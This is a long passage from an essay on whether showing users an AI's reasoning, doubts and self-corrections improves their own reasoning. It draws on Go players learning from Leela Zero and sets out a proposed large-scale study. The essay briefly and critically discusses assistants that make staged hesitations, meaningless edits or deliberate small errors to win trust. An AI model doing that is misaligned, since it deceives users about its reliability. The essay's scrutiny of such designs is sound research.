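*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a study in which people could choose whether to take an AI's advice. People who declined it were more confident when their responses were more complete, which suggests that they had some idea of how well they had done. Among people who relied on the advice, confidence in themselves or in the AI was unrelated to accuracy. These people started out less sure of their own abilities, so the advice may not have caused the difference.

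People can drift towards someone else's level of confidence without learning when to doubt. An assistant that gives 95% confidence on one question and 55% on the next, and explains why, might teach users which features of a question should lower their confidence. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing users varied, well-explained confidence levels, then asking them to rate their confidence in their own answers to new questions.

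### Learning from people who struggle

The idea that learners benefit from seeing doubt and recovery comes from research on how people learn by watching others. In *Peer Models* (1985), the psychologists Dale Schunk and Antoinette Hanson worked with children who had trouble with subtraction. Some watched another child master it quickly, some watched a child who struggled at first and gradually improved, some watched a teacher, and some watched nobody. All of the children then received subtraction lessons.

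Children who had watched another child became more confident that they could learn, and did better afterwards, than those who had watched the teacher. Whether the child on the screen had struggled made no significant difference. But in a follow-up on fractions, *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors* (Schunk, Hanson and Cox, 1987), watching one child who struggled and recovered led to more skill and confidence than watching one who performed flawlessly. Watching three flawless children worked about as well as watching children who struggled.

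The usual explanation is that a child who sees someone like them overcome a difficulty concludes that they can do it too. The children in the follow-up did rate the struggling models as closer to their own ability. This effect probably doesn't carry over to AI, because users have little reason to draw the same conclusion from a system that solves problems far beyond their ability. Even a human teacher was a less effective model than another child. The children also had lessons and practice after watching, which a reasoning trace doesn't provide. The method of recovery could still carry over, such as going back to check the borrowed ten, because the steps are the same for a person and an AI.

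Teachers who admit ignorance are a closer parallel to an assistant that says "I'm not sure". Tenelle Porter, Mark Leary and Andrei Cimpian's *Teachers' Intellectual Humility Benefits Adolescents' Interest and Learning* (2024) argues that such admissions help students. Much of that benefit may depend on the teacher's position. Teachers who say they don't know risk losing some standing with the students they grade, which makes it safer for those students to admit confusion. An assistant risks nothing, and most users are alone with it rather than in a class. Students may also become more interested in a subject without getting better at noticing when they are wrong.

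### Visible changes of mind

People respond socially to machines, so the findings about humans may partly carry over to AI. In Sun and colleagues' study, some participants said that seeing the AI correct itself helped them most. But a correction on the screen can come about in different ways, some more useful to a learner than others.

In a real correction, the model finds a mistake and changes its answer because of it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 models without a separate reasoning stage and found that they often failed to fix an error in their own text when they could fix the identical error in the user's. The researchers had planted most of these errors. They also found that words such as "Wait" can trigger correction, so a "Wait" in a reasoning trace can help the model reach a better answer.

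A scripted correction is one that a designer adds for effect. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) compared three chatbots with the same underlying content: one typed quickly and smoothly, one hesitated, and one hesitated and edited its own text. The software chose the edits at random, for example by swapping a word for a synonym, so they corrected nothing. In a preliminary experiment, people preferred the self-editing chatbot, found it more natural and trustworthy, and took its edits as a sign of intelligence. They least liked the chatbot that hesitated without editing, and called it "dumb" and "robotic".

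Spoken hesitation can have a similar effect. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 61 people did a task with a voice assistant that spoke either fluently or with hesitations, and those who heard the hesitations rated it more competent. Both results are understandable, because pausing and rewording usually do indicate thought in humans, and users can't tell that a program has picked the pauses.

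Doubt in a reasoning trace can be hard to classify. A model may write "let me double-check" and then catch an error, or write it and then repeat its earlier conclusion. Both look equally careful to a reader who skims. The repetition can appear even if training doesn't aim to make the model look careful, because a habit that sometimes catches errors will also appear when there are none.

Readers can still look for the reason behind a correction or a double-check. The correction "7. Wait, 3 divides both numbers as well, so 7 is too small" gives a reason that anyone can confirm, and readers can use the same check next time. "Let me double-check. Yes, 21" doesn't show what was checked, so readers have nothing to confirm or copy. Corrections are therefore most likely to teach something when they show what exposed the mistake.

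### The few direct tests

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the closest direct test of an AI that corrects itself. In the study, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that at one point made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. The researchers had scripted both the error and the correction, but the claim really was false, so for users the correction was genuine.

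| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Trustworthiness of Drew (1 to 7) | Expertise of Drew (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. One participant said the correction made Drew seem more honest, and another said small errors made it "feel more real".

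Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility. Their data don't fully support this, because they measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Drew may have lost some trust in every group, but less when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee also describe an earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people thought an agent that corrected its own errors was more capable than one that made none. If that holds for assistants, a company could gain trust by letting its assistant make and fix small mistakes, which would be a bad reason for users to trust it.

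There are very few other tests. Sen and Lee list only two earlier studies of trust and belief in which a machine repaired its own error, and both measured trust but not whether people changed their beliefs. Zhou and Hu also noted that researchers had rarely tested chatbots that openly correct themselves while typing. None of these experiments measured whether users became more willing to revise their own answers, so there is no direct evidence that visible self-correction teaches users to correct themselves.

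A fairly simple experiment could test whether seeing an assistant change its mind improves how users reason. Everyone would use an assistant that gave the same final answers, but some people would see its real corrections and the reasons for them, some would see meaningless hesitations of the same length, and some would see neither. Later, without the assistant, they would answer new questions, then get one more piece of evidence on each and a chance to change their answers. Half of the evidence should be misleading or irrelevant, because people who had only learned to change their minds more often would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

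## Go players and programs that show their analysis

Experiments with AI displays usually last minutes or weeks, but professional Go is a case that lasted years. The whole profession first saw only an AI's decisions and later saw its analysis too. In Go, two players take turns placing black or white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Archives record the moves of many professional games, so researchers can compare how people played before and after each new program.

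### From AlphaGo to Leela Zero

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Professionals argued about why AlphaGo had played its stranger moves, but they could see only the moves themselves. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, but never released the program. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a free program that used similar methods. Add-on tools such as Lizzie let anyone load a position and study it.

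Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, list what players could learn from each program:

| | AlphaGo's published games | Leela Zero with an analysis tool |
|---|---|---|
| The move played | Yes | Yes |
| Other moves it considered | No | Yes, each with an estimated chance of winning |
| How it expected play to continue | No | Yes |
| Its verdict on a player's own idea | No | Yes, for any move the player tried |

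In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), the same researchers tested whether the difference mattered. They had the results of 30,995 matches between 357 Korean professionals, and records of about 1.3 million moves played between January 2014 and March 2020. Not every match had a full record, since 1.3 million moves would fill only about 6,000 matches at an average of 216 moves each.

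### The cost of a move

To score the moves, the researchers used what they call the human-AI gap:

Gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

Leela Zero estimates a player's chance of winning after the move it would play and after the move the player makes. Suppose it is Black's turn early in a game. Leela Zero would play in an empty corner, and it estimates that Black would then have a 54% chance of winning. Black plays on the side instead, and the estimate is 49%, so the gap is 5 percentage points. If Black had played in the corner, the gap would have been zero. If the gaps for Black's next four moves are 0, 1, 0 and 4 points, the average gap over the five moves is 2 points.

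The professionals lost an average of 3.52 points per move, but half of their moves lost 1.68 points or less. Most moves were nearly as good as the program's, and a minority lost much more.

Leela Zero both taught the players and scores their moves, so their gaps could have shrunk because they imitated its style, even if they played no better. But some evidence suggests that the measure tracks real skill. Winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 points against 3.88, leaving out the end of the game). The gap was also smaller when a 13-year-old professional is known to have cheated by secretly using a program in an online match in 2020. Over the first 50 moves, it averaged 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her others.

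### Little change, then improvement

After AlphaGo's victory, the average gap barely changed. After Leela Zero's release, it fell clearly in each player's first 50 moves (roughly the first 100 moves of the game), with no visible improvement in later moves.

Something else might have changed in late 2017, so the researchers looked for professionals who had missed the new programs. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military. While serving, players spend most of their time on base, can enter at most one tournament a month, and lack the time and powerful computers needed to study with a program. The researchers compared players whose service had kept them from the programs for at least six months with players who weren't serving. The gap shrank for players with access and was significantly smaller in most months after Leela Zero's release, but it stayed roughly flat for the soldiers.

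The table, based on the 2020 version of the study, shows the change in the gap for players with access minus the change for soldiers, in percentage points. A negative number means that players with access improved more.

| Period | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo, before Leela Zero | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Only the second difference is statistically significant. But the estimate of the first is so imprecise that the true effect in the AlphaGo period could have been as large as the effect after Leela Zero. The comparison is therefore good evidence that access to the programs helped, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo's moves alone didn't.

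Military service might also have made people play worse for other reasons. To check, the researchers compared players who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, with players who didn't, and found no significant difference in the gap.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a larger improvement among professionals from several countries. It analysed 749,190 moves by 1,241 players between 2015 and 2019. In the first 30 moves of the game, the average gap had been 2.47 points, and it fell by about 0.76 points, or 30%, once a strong program was publicly available. The improvement may be larger partly because the study compared play before and after that point, without a group that lacked access. Players under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.27 points more than older players, and their share of wins against them rose from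 53.1% to 58.5%. With other differences held constant, their chance of winning rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

### Was it the analysis?

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned once they could see the AI's reasoning process. Their data are consistent with this, but also with several other explanations, because Leela Zero gave players much more than a view of its analysis.

A general improvement over time is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which shares two of its four authors with the earlier study, used a different program, KataGo, to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. The soldiers' flat results also count against a general upward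 trend.

Delayed learning from AlphaGo is harder to rule out. Professionals may have needed a year or more to learn its style, and DeepMind published AlphaGo's 50 games against itself only five months before Leela Zero came out. The evidence from the soldiers doesn't rule it out, because they were also cut off from their colleagues' arguments about AlphaGo.

The timing is uncertain. Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave it a method like AlphaGo's. In one of their models, play was about 0.22 points better in the first quarter after that update, and the improvement grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. Such a gradual rise is hard to attribute to one release. If some professionals were already studying privately with Leela in the spring of 2017, they had more than AlphaGo's moves to learn from. That would make the boundary between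 the two periods less clear, but it wouldn't show that the moves alone helped, since play had changed so little by October.

Players might also have memorised the program's openings, which would explain why only early moves improved. The 2023 study tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 of the game improved, although 99% of games have left every earlier game behind by move 21.
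- Players also improved in their replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players may still have memorised some moves. A game that is new as a whole can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner, and a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be one that another program recommends.

The most serious rival explanation for players' improvement is practice with instant feedback. Anyone with Leela Zero could play a superhuman opponent at any hour and learn immediately which moves had been mistakes. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, who described a drop in the chance of winning from 60% to 40% as an error and one from 80% to 20% as a critical mistake. Before the programs, players replayed their games together and debated which moves had been wrong. Shin Jin-seo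 said this had become "almost meaningless". After the programs arrived, professionals made about a third fewer errors of 10 points or more per game.

The evidence from the soldiers can't distinguish this explanation from the one that Shin, Kim and Kim prefer, because the soldiers went without the opponent, the feedback and the analysis at the same time. An experiment could have separated the two by giving some professionals Leela Zero only as an opponent, others its estimates of their chances of winning as well, and others the full analysis.

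### New moves

The 2023 study also looked at whether professionals became more original. For each game, the researchers found the first move at which the sequence of play no longer matched any earlier game in the archive. That move tended to come sooner after the strong programs arrived.

These new moves also got better. Before the programs, a new move was on average about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one at the same stage of the game. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse, because new moves had improved by about 1.1 points and familiar ones by about 0.6.

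Some of the new moves may have come from the programs. To allow for this, the researchers added to the archive 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, as if people had seen them before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed. This makes simple copying less likely, but it doesn't prove that the ideas were the players' own, because a professional could generate many more such games at home.

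### Evidence from chess

Chess provides a test of practice without analysis. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. During those twelve years, Western players gained about 11 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. An 11-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. Soviet players caught up after 1989.

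The improvement was larger when people played White, as we would expect if the computers caused it. Early machines always opened the same way when they played White, so people usually practised against them as White.

Choi and colleagues point out that these machines offered only a single move. People can therefore improve by playing against a program that doesn't show its analysis. But the gain was small, and only players weaker than the computers of the time improved. This may explain why professional Go players didn't improve after the release of Crazy Stone, a 2015 program far weaker than they were. Leela and Leela Zero may have helped partly because they gave players their first chance to play, whenever they liked, against an opponent stronger than any professional.

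But Western players with access to chess computers became worse at punishing other people's blunders, probably because the computers they trained with don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, for ideas that human players don't normally use. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

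These percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the grandmasters and 16 for the fourth, so the gains range from one extra puzzle to five. Nobody tried the second set without the teaching, so easier puzzles or a warm-up effect could explain some of the gain. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from calculations alone, as one would expect from the Go study.

### Is a Go program's analysis reasoning?

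Leela Zero's analysis shows moves and percentages, while a reasoning trace from an AI assistant is made of sentences, which usually include reasons. Someone who sees that one move gives a 54% chance of winning and another 49% still has to work out why the first is better. Choi and colleagues likewise write that AI gives feedback on whether a choice is good but doesn't yet explain why. Even top players don't understand all of the programs' moves, according to an *MIT Technology Review* feature quoted on a chess programming forum (towforce, 2026, *Article*).

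The reason for a move in Go is often what happens next. If the program expects White to answer in a certain place and Black to gain the corner, a professional can see the purpose of the move from that sequence. The sequence also comes from the search the program used to choose its move, so it is more likely to be faithful to how the program chose than a written reasoning trace, which can leave out what decided the answer. But the win percentages come from a neural network, and nobody can read from it why it prefers one position to another.

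For a learner, the analysis is perhaps most like a worked example that is scored but not explained. Professionals had to work out the explanations themselves, the kind of effort that helped people who got an explanation without the answer. In a comment on Karlsson's essay about Go, one strong amateur describes top players "diving deep into variations" and relating them to similar positions they know. A reasoning trace already includes an explanation, so its reader can skip that work.

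The Go study therefore suggests that experts can learn from a stronger program when they can examine its choices in detail. This is a narrower claim than that seeing an AI's reasoning teaches people to reason. The result is encouraging for interactive tools, but it is much weaker evidence about a panel of text that the user reads once or leaves closed.

### Why professionals were likely to learn

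Professional Go players' income depends on playing well, and they already spent much of their time studying, whereas most users of an assistant just want the answer.

They also had to play without help. Tournaments ban programs, so a player who hadn't understood an idea couldn't look it up at the board. An assistant's user can usually ask again next time, and has less reason to remember. (The ban isn't perfect, as the cheating case shows, but most of the moves in these studies come from before the pandemic moved matches online.)

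Go programs gave players fast, precise feedback and were much stronger than any human. An AI assistant can offer similar feedback in school mathematics, where it is nearly always right, but it can't give a trustworthy percentage score to someone's argument that a speed limit prevented 20 crashes.

Finally, players could test moves against the program as much as they liked. A professional who disagreed with one of its moves could play an alternative and see how the program would exploit it. A user can also propose a different step to an assistant and ask what goes wrong, but the user has to think of that step first.

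Even under these conditions, players benefited unequally. Older professionals improved less than younger ones, and players in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower, improved less than those in China and South Korea. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest, but the strongest still gained a lot. Their gains seem to conflict with the finding that worked examples stop helping people as they gain experience. A likely explanation is that even the best professionals still had much to learn from these programs.

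## Measuring the effect across millions of users

Researchers could study Go players because archives held their moves and a program could score each one. Nobody keeps a similar record of how well people reason without their AI assistants, so someone would have to create one. The companies that run the assistants are in the best position to help because they can turn the reasoning display on or off for any account.

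### Two separate effects

The effect of showing reasoning is the difference in unassisted reasoning between people whose assistant shows its reasoning and people whose assistant does not. Everything else should be identical, including the model, its answers and the usage limits.

Measuring the effect of having an assistant requires a comparison with people who use AI less or not at all, because seeing an assistant's reasoning can help users and still not make up for the practice they miss.

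A company can vary whether its assistant shows its reasoning without asking users to do anything, but it can't take AI away from them for six months, because they would switch to a rival. The practical option is to pay a random group of volunteers to stop using assistants for a month or two, and pay another group the same amount to carry on as usual. Both groups should take the same tests as the users in the display experiment, so that researchers can compare the effect of seeing an assistant's reasoning with the effect of using an assistant at all.

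### How the study would run

1. The company invites a random sample of users to answer a few questions without AI.
2. It randomly assigns each account that completes the test to one of two versions for six months. One shows the usual reasoning summary and the other shows the same answers with no reasoning panel.
3. Everyone takes another test without AI, with new questions, after one, three and six months.
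4. At the end of each later test, researchers measure reliance and then trust.

The company should assign each account, rather than each conversation, to show the reasoning or hide it. If the display varied between conversations, everyone would see some of it, and it would be impossible to tell whose reasoning it had changed. Testing people before assigning them prevents the display from influencing who joins. The test after one month would measure what people learn quickly, and the test after six months would show whether it lasts.

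Each person would answer about five questions drawn at random from a large pool and say how sure they are of each answer, so that the test also measures calibration. One question might describe a school whose exam results improved after it banned phones, and ask which fact would most weaken the claim that the ban caused the improvement. The next screen would add that results rose just as much at nearby schools without a ban, and ask whether the claim is now more likely, less likely or about as likely as before. Other people would instead read that the school had also repainted its gym, which should not affect how likely they think the claim is.

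To measure reliance, researchers could show people a mix of right and wrong answers from an assistant, without its reasoning, and count how many of each they accept. Afterwards, they could explain which answers were wrong. Questions about trust should come last, because asking people how much they trust an assistant may make them warier of it.

### How many people it needs

Most users probably never open the reasoning panel, so a study of all users has to detect a small average effect. If a tenth of users read the panel and gain 0.2 standard deviations each, the average gain is 0.02. Someone with the panel would then outscore someone without it about 50.6% of the time.

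The number of test-takers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the average gain in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. Because *d* is squared, a gain one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many people. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of the people invited take the test.

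| Share who read the display | Gain among readers | Average gain | Test-takers per group | Invitations per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 390 | 7,800 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 4,400 | 87,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 39,000 | 785,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

The third row comes to about 1.57 million invitations for the two groups combined. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes an effect of 0.2, which is two-thirds of the average gain that Abrami and colleagues found from deliberately teaching critical thinking. The fourth row may be more realistic.

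Two practical problems raise the numbers further. Some people will take the first test but not the last. If 60% return after six months, the study needs 65,000 people per group at the start. Five questions also measure one person's reasoning poorly. If only 40% of the variation in scores came from real differences in ability and the rest from luck, the number of people who must finish in each group would rise from 39,000 to about 98,000. Adjusting for scores on the first test would reduce this only to about 82,000, because that test is just as short. With both problems, the study needs about 5.5 million invitations. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, so the study would invite about half a percent of them.

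If 100 million of a billion users gained 0.2 and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be only 0.02, but those 100 million people would have benefited at almost no cost to the companies.

An estimate of zero would also be informative. With 39,000 people per group, the margin of error is about ±0.014, so a gain of more than about 0.14 among readers would be unlikely. We could learn almost nothing about the average user from a study with a few hundred people per group.

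Small studies would also favour the sceptics. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, a reasoning summary raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the display had that effect on everyone who was given it, whether or not they opened the panel, a study could detect it with 175 people per group. A study with 2,000 people per group would then probably find more trust but no significant improvement in reasoning, even if a tenth of users were learning a lot.

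The cheapest remedy is to invite only people who have recently opened the panel and remove it for a random half of them. If 60% of the other half kept reading it, the average gain would be 0.12, and the study would need about 1,100 test-takers per group, or 22,000 invitations. The results would apply only to people who already like reading the reasoning. If those people had learned most of what they could from the panel before the study began, removing it would make little difference, so the company should also run a version with new accounts.

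Suppose that giving up AI assistants changed people's reasoning by 0.1 standard deviations, but only half of the people paid to stop using them did so. The average difference between the groups would be 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting it would require about 6,300 people per group. Detecting a larger effect would require fewer people.

### Readers and non-readers

Comparing people who read the display with people who don't could overstate its effect, because people who read reasoning panels are probably keener to begin with. Suppose 1,000 people have the display, and the 100 who read it later get 70% of the questions right while the other 900 get 60%. The gap is 10 points, but those 100 might have got 68% without the display, in which case it raised their scores by only 2 points.

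The group without the display is a fair comparison because it contains about as many keen people, though nobody can identify them. Its average would be 60.8%, compared with 61% for the group with the display, so the real effect is 0.2 percentage points on average. Comparing everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did with it, is called intention-to-treat analysis. A company needs this comparison when deciding whether to include the panel.

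Researchers can then estimate the effect on actual readers:

Effect on readers = average effect ÷ share who read the display

Here the formula gives 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2 points, which matches the difference between 68% and 70%. It works only if the display has no effect on people who don't read it, which is doubtful because they can still see a timer showing that the assistant is thinking. Suppose readers gain 0.2 standard deviations, but the timer reassures everyone else, so they think a little less and lose 0.01. The average gain would fall from 0.02 to 0.011, and the formula would put the gain among readers at 0.11, little more than half the true figure.

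The company can record who opens the panel, but not who reads it. If half of the people who open it close it without reading, the estimated effect per opener will be half the effect per reader. Researchers could learn more by sorting everyone by how often they opened the panel before the study. They would have this information for both groups, so they could fairly compare the frequent openers in one group with those in the other. If the gain appears only among frequent openers, reading is probably the cause.

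### What could go wrong

AI use during the test is the most serious threat, because it could make greater trust in the assistant look like better reasoning. If the display makes people trust the assistant more, they may also be more likely to consult it during the test. Suppose 10% of the people without the display cheat, 12% of the people with it do, and cheating raises a score by a full standard deviation. The group with the display would score 0.02 standard deviations higher without anyone having learned anything, and that is the size of gain the study is designed to detect. The company can see whether someone sent the question to its own assistant, but not to a rival's. Paying people for taking part rather than for their score would remove one reason to cheat. Researchers could also supervise a few thousand people by video and check whether the gap between the groups stays the same, though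 a sample of that size would reveal only fairly large differences in cheating.

Selective dropout could hide a real gain or create a false one. Suppose 50% of people without the display return for the last test, and 52% of people with it do because they like the assistant a little more. The extra people make up nearly 4% of those who return in that group. If they are casual users who score half a standard deviation below the rest, they will lower the group's average by 0.019 standard deviations and cancel almost the whole gain. Researchers would easily notice the difference in return rates and could compare the first-test scores of those who left. They could also offer a random sample of the missing people more money to come back and take the test.

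Many people use several assistants, so some in the group without the display will read reasoning elsewhere. If a fifth of the people in that group who would have read the display do this, the average difference between the groups falls from 0.02 to 0.016, and the study needs 61,000 people per group to detect it. Researchers can ask participants about their use of other assistants but can't prevent it.

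Leaked questions are less of a problem. With a pool of 1,000 questions and five per person, about 200 people in each group would answer each question at each test, so a single leak would affect few scores. Both groups draw from the same pool, so leaks mostly add noise. Researchers should still retire any question whose scores jump, and add new ones for each test.

The test might also be too narrow to measure reasoning. A test made up only of puzzles like those people ask assistants about would measure near transfer at best, and one made up only of questions far from anything an assistant displays might miss real but modest learning. A mixture would avoid both problems but give researchers several results to choose from, so they should announce in advance which score at which date will count as the answer.

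### Cheaper evidence

Nobody has run this study, and people draw conclusions from evidence that is easier to get. Each kind leaves out something important.

| Evidence | Who holds the data | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | AI companies, though some logs are public | How often users question or build on answers | What users can do alone |
| Surveys | The researchers who run them | What people say about their use of AI and their thinking | Whether one causes the other |
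| Staggered releases | AI companies | Changes after a display arrives | Reasoning skill, unless someone tests it |
| Outages | Other services, such as coding sites | What people do when the assistant disappears | Slow changes in skill |
| National assessments | Governments and the OECD | Supervised, unassisted performance | Which displays pupils saw |

### Conversation logs

The main advantage of logs is their size. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128,569 public conversations about coding or writing, containing 491,685 user messages, and classified each message by how much effort it showed, using levels much like Chi's scale of engagement. In 31.9% of messages, users at least engaged with what the assistant had written, for instance by applying it or asking a follow-up question. In 4.9%, they did something constructive,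 such as testing an idea or revising an explanation.

Constructive messages were more common in coding (5–15%, depending on the collection) than in writing (2–5%), perhaps because a failing program gives people something to investigate. The odds that a user's next message would be constructive were also 1.7 to 2.9 times as high after the assistant explained something as after other answers, depending on what the user had written before. This mildly supports the idea that showing reasons makes people think, but the explanations weren't randomly assigned, and people may get them on the problems that interest them most.

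Logs record only what people type, so someone who reads a solution closely and closes the window looks the same as someone who copies it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't include later learning. The 4.9% therefore measures how often people visibly do things that tend to help them learn, not how many learn.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, came closer to the question of reasoning displays, because some of their logs include the model's reasoning trace. They studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these, the user responded to a checkable claim. In 28.7% of those cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging").

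After adjustment for topic, model and length, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 1.28 times as high for answers with a reasoning trace as for other answers. So if people normally challenged 10 answers for every 70 they accepted, they would challenge about 13 for every 70 when the answers had a trace. The figure for checking was 1.21, but it was so uncertain that the true one could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.63.

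This finding seems to conflict with the sceptic's view, since a trace that only made people complacent should draw fewer objections. But the logs don't show whether anyone opened the trace, or whether the objections were right. Models may also produce traces on harder questions, where they make more mistakes for users to object to. The results also differed between the two collections of conversations. Traces were more strongly associated with challenging than with checking in one collection, and the reverse was true in the other. People who check an answer with a search engine and then carry on are counted as accepting it.

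Logs would be much more useful inside the randomised study. The company could compare how often people check or challenge answers with and without the display, for every account and not just for people who agree to be tested. To detect a change of half a percentage point from 28.7%, it would need one reply from each of about 128,000 people per group. The comparison would show whether the display makes people scrutinise answers more, but only while they have the assistant.

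### Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. The respondents came through social media, and 48% had doctorates, so they are far from typical. Younger respondents used AI more and scored lower, so age could produce a correlation even if AI had no effect.

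The paper also gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The text cites a third table as evidence of the effect of AI use, but that table's rows are education, gender, occupation and age. In September 2025, Gerlich published a correction that replaced a table that had duplicated another. The education figures are still identical in the two tables, although one concerns critical thinking and the other how often people do things that require deep thought. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected, but it is hard to put much weight on the size of the correlation.

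Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI at work about 936 examples of tasks. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. This fits the sceptic's account of trust. But the survey relied on people's own reports of their thinking on particular tasks, and Lee and colleagues note that people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. Someone who puts little effort into checking a routine email may also be using their time well, and may reason as well as ever when it matters.

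Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities on their trust in AI, how routinely they used it and their habits of thought. In their statistical model, trust leads to routine use, and routine use weakens those habits. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported significantly less engagement with their coursework, which the researchers define as reflection, a need to understand and critical thinking. Experience with AI didn't protect students from this loss of engagement.

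The direction of the arrows comes from the theory, not the data. Students who don't much like thinking things through may hand more work to AI, and a one-time survey would look the same if AI use had changed their habits instead. Surveying the same students again a year later could show whether heavy use came before the change in habits, but it wouldn't rule out a common cause such as a heavier workload.

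All three surveys measure AI use as a whole, so even a perfect version of any of them could only compare more AI use with less and couldn't measure the effect of showing users the reasoning.

### Releases, outages and school tests

Companies often release features to some users before others. If a company gave a feature to a random tenth of its accounts each month, it would have a randomised experiment at almost no extra cost, although only 40% of accounts would still lack the feature after six months. More often, companies release features by country or subscription. Paying customers, who differ from other users, may get a reasoning display first. Researchers can compare how each group changes over time, as the Go researchers did with soldiers and other professionals, but only if someone measured reasoning before and after the release. Anthropic's move from raw traces to summaries would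 have made an interesting case, but nobody seems to have been testing its users at the time.

Outages are closer to random, because nobody plans them. When an assistant fails for an afternoon, researchers could look at whether programmers fix fewer bugs or pupils finish less homework. They would need data from somewhere other than the AI company's logs, which don't record what people do while the service is down. Such a study would resemble the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people lost their assistant without warning and then solved fewer problems. A drop in work during an outage may mean that people have lost a skill, or only that they had planned their day around the tool. It can't show whether they would have coped better if the assistant had displayed its reasoning.

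The great strength of national and international school tests is that pupils take them under supervision and mostly without AI. The best known is PISA, which the OECD runs for 15-year-olds. Schwartz (2026) reported in *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* that the 2025 results, published in September 2026, showed declines in three subjects. Most pupils now use chatbots for schoolwork, and those who use them daily tend to have lower science scores, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026).

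The decline in test scores may have little to do with chatbots. Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that pupils who used AI once or twice a week did about as well as those who didn't use it. If chatbots steadily eroded skill, these moderate users would probably have done a little worse. Some pupils may also use AI every day because they are struggling, and Hong warns of a negative feedback loop, in which daily use would then make them struggle more. The OECD itself cautions that the results don't prove causation.

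PISA could still contribute to a better study. A country could randomly assign some schools an assistant that shows its reasoning and others the same assistant with its reasoning hidden. The next round of national tests would then provide a supervised result for every pupil. Because schools would have to agree to take part and a country has a limited number of them, the study would detect large effects better than small ones.

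### Trials that lasted weeks

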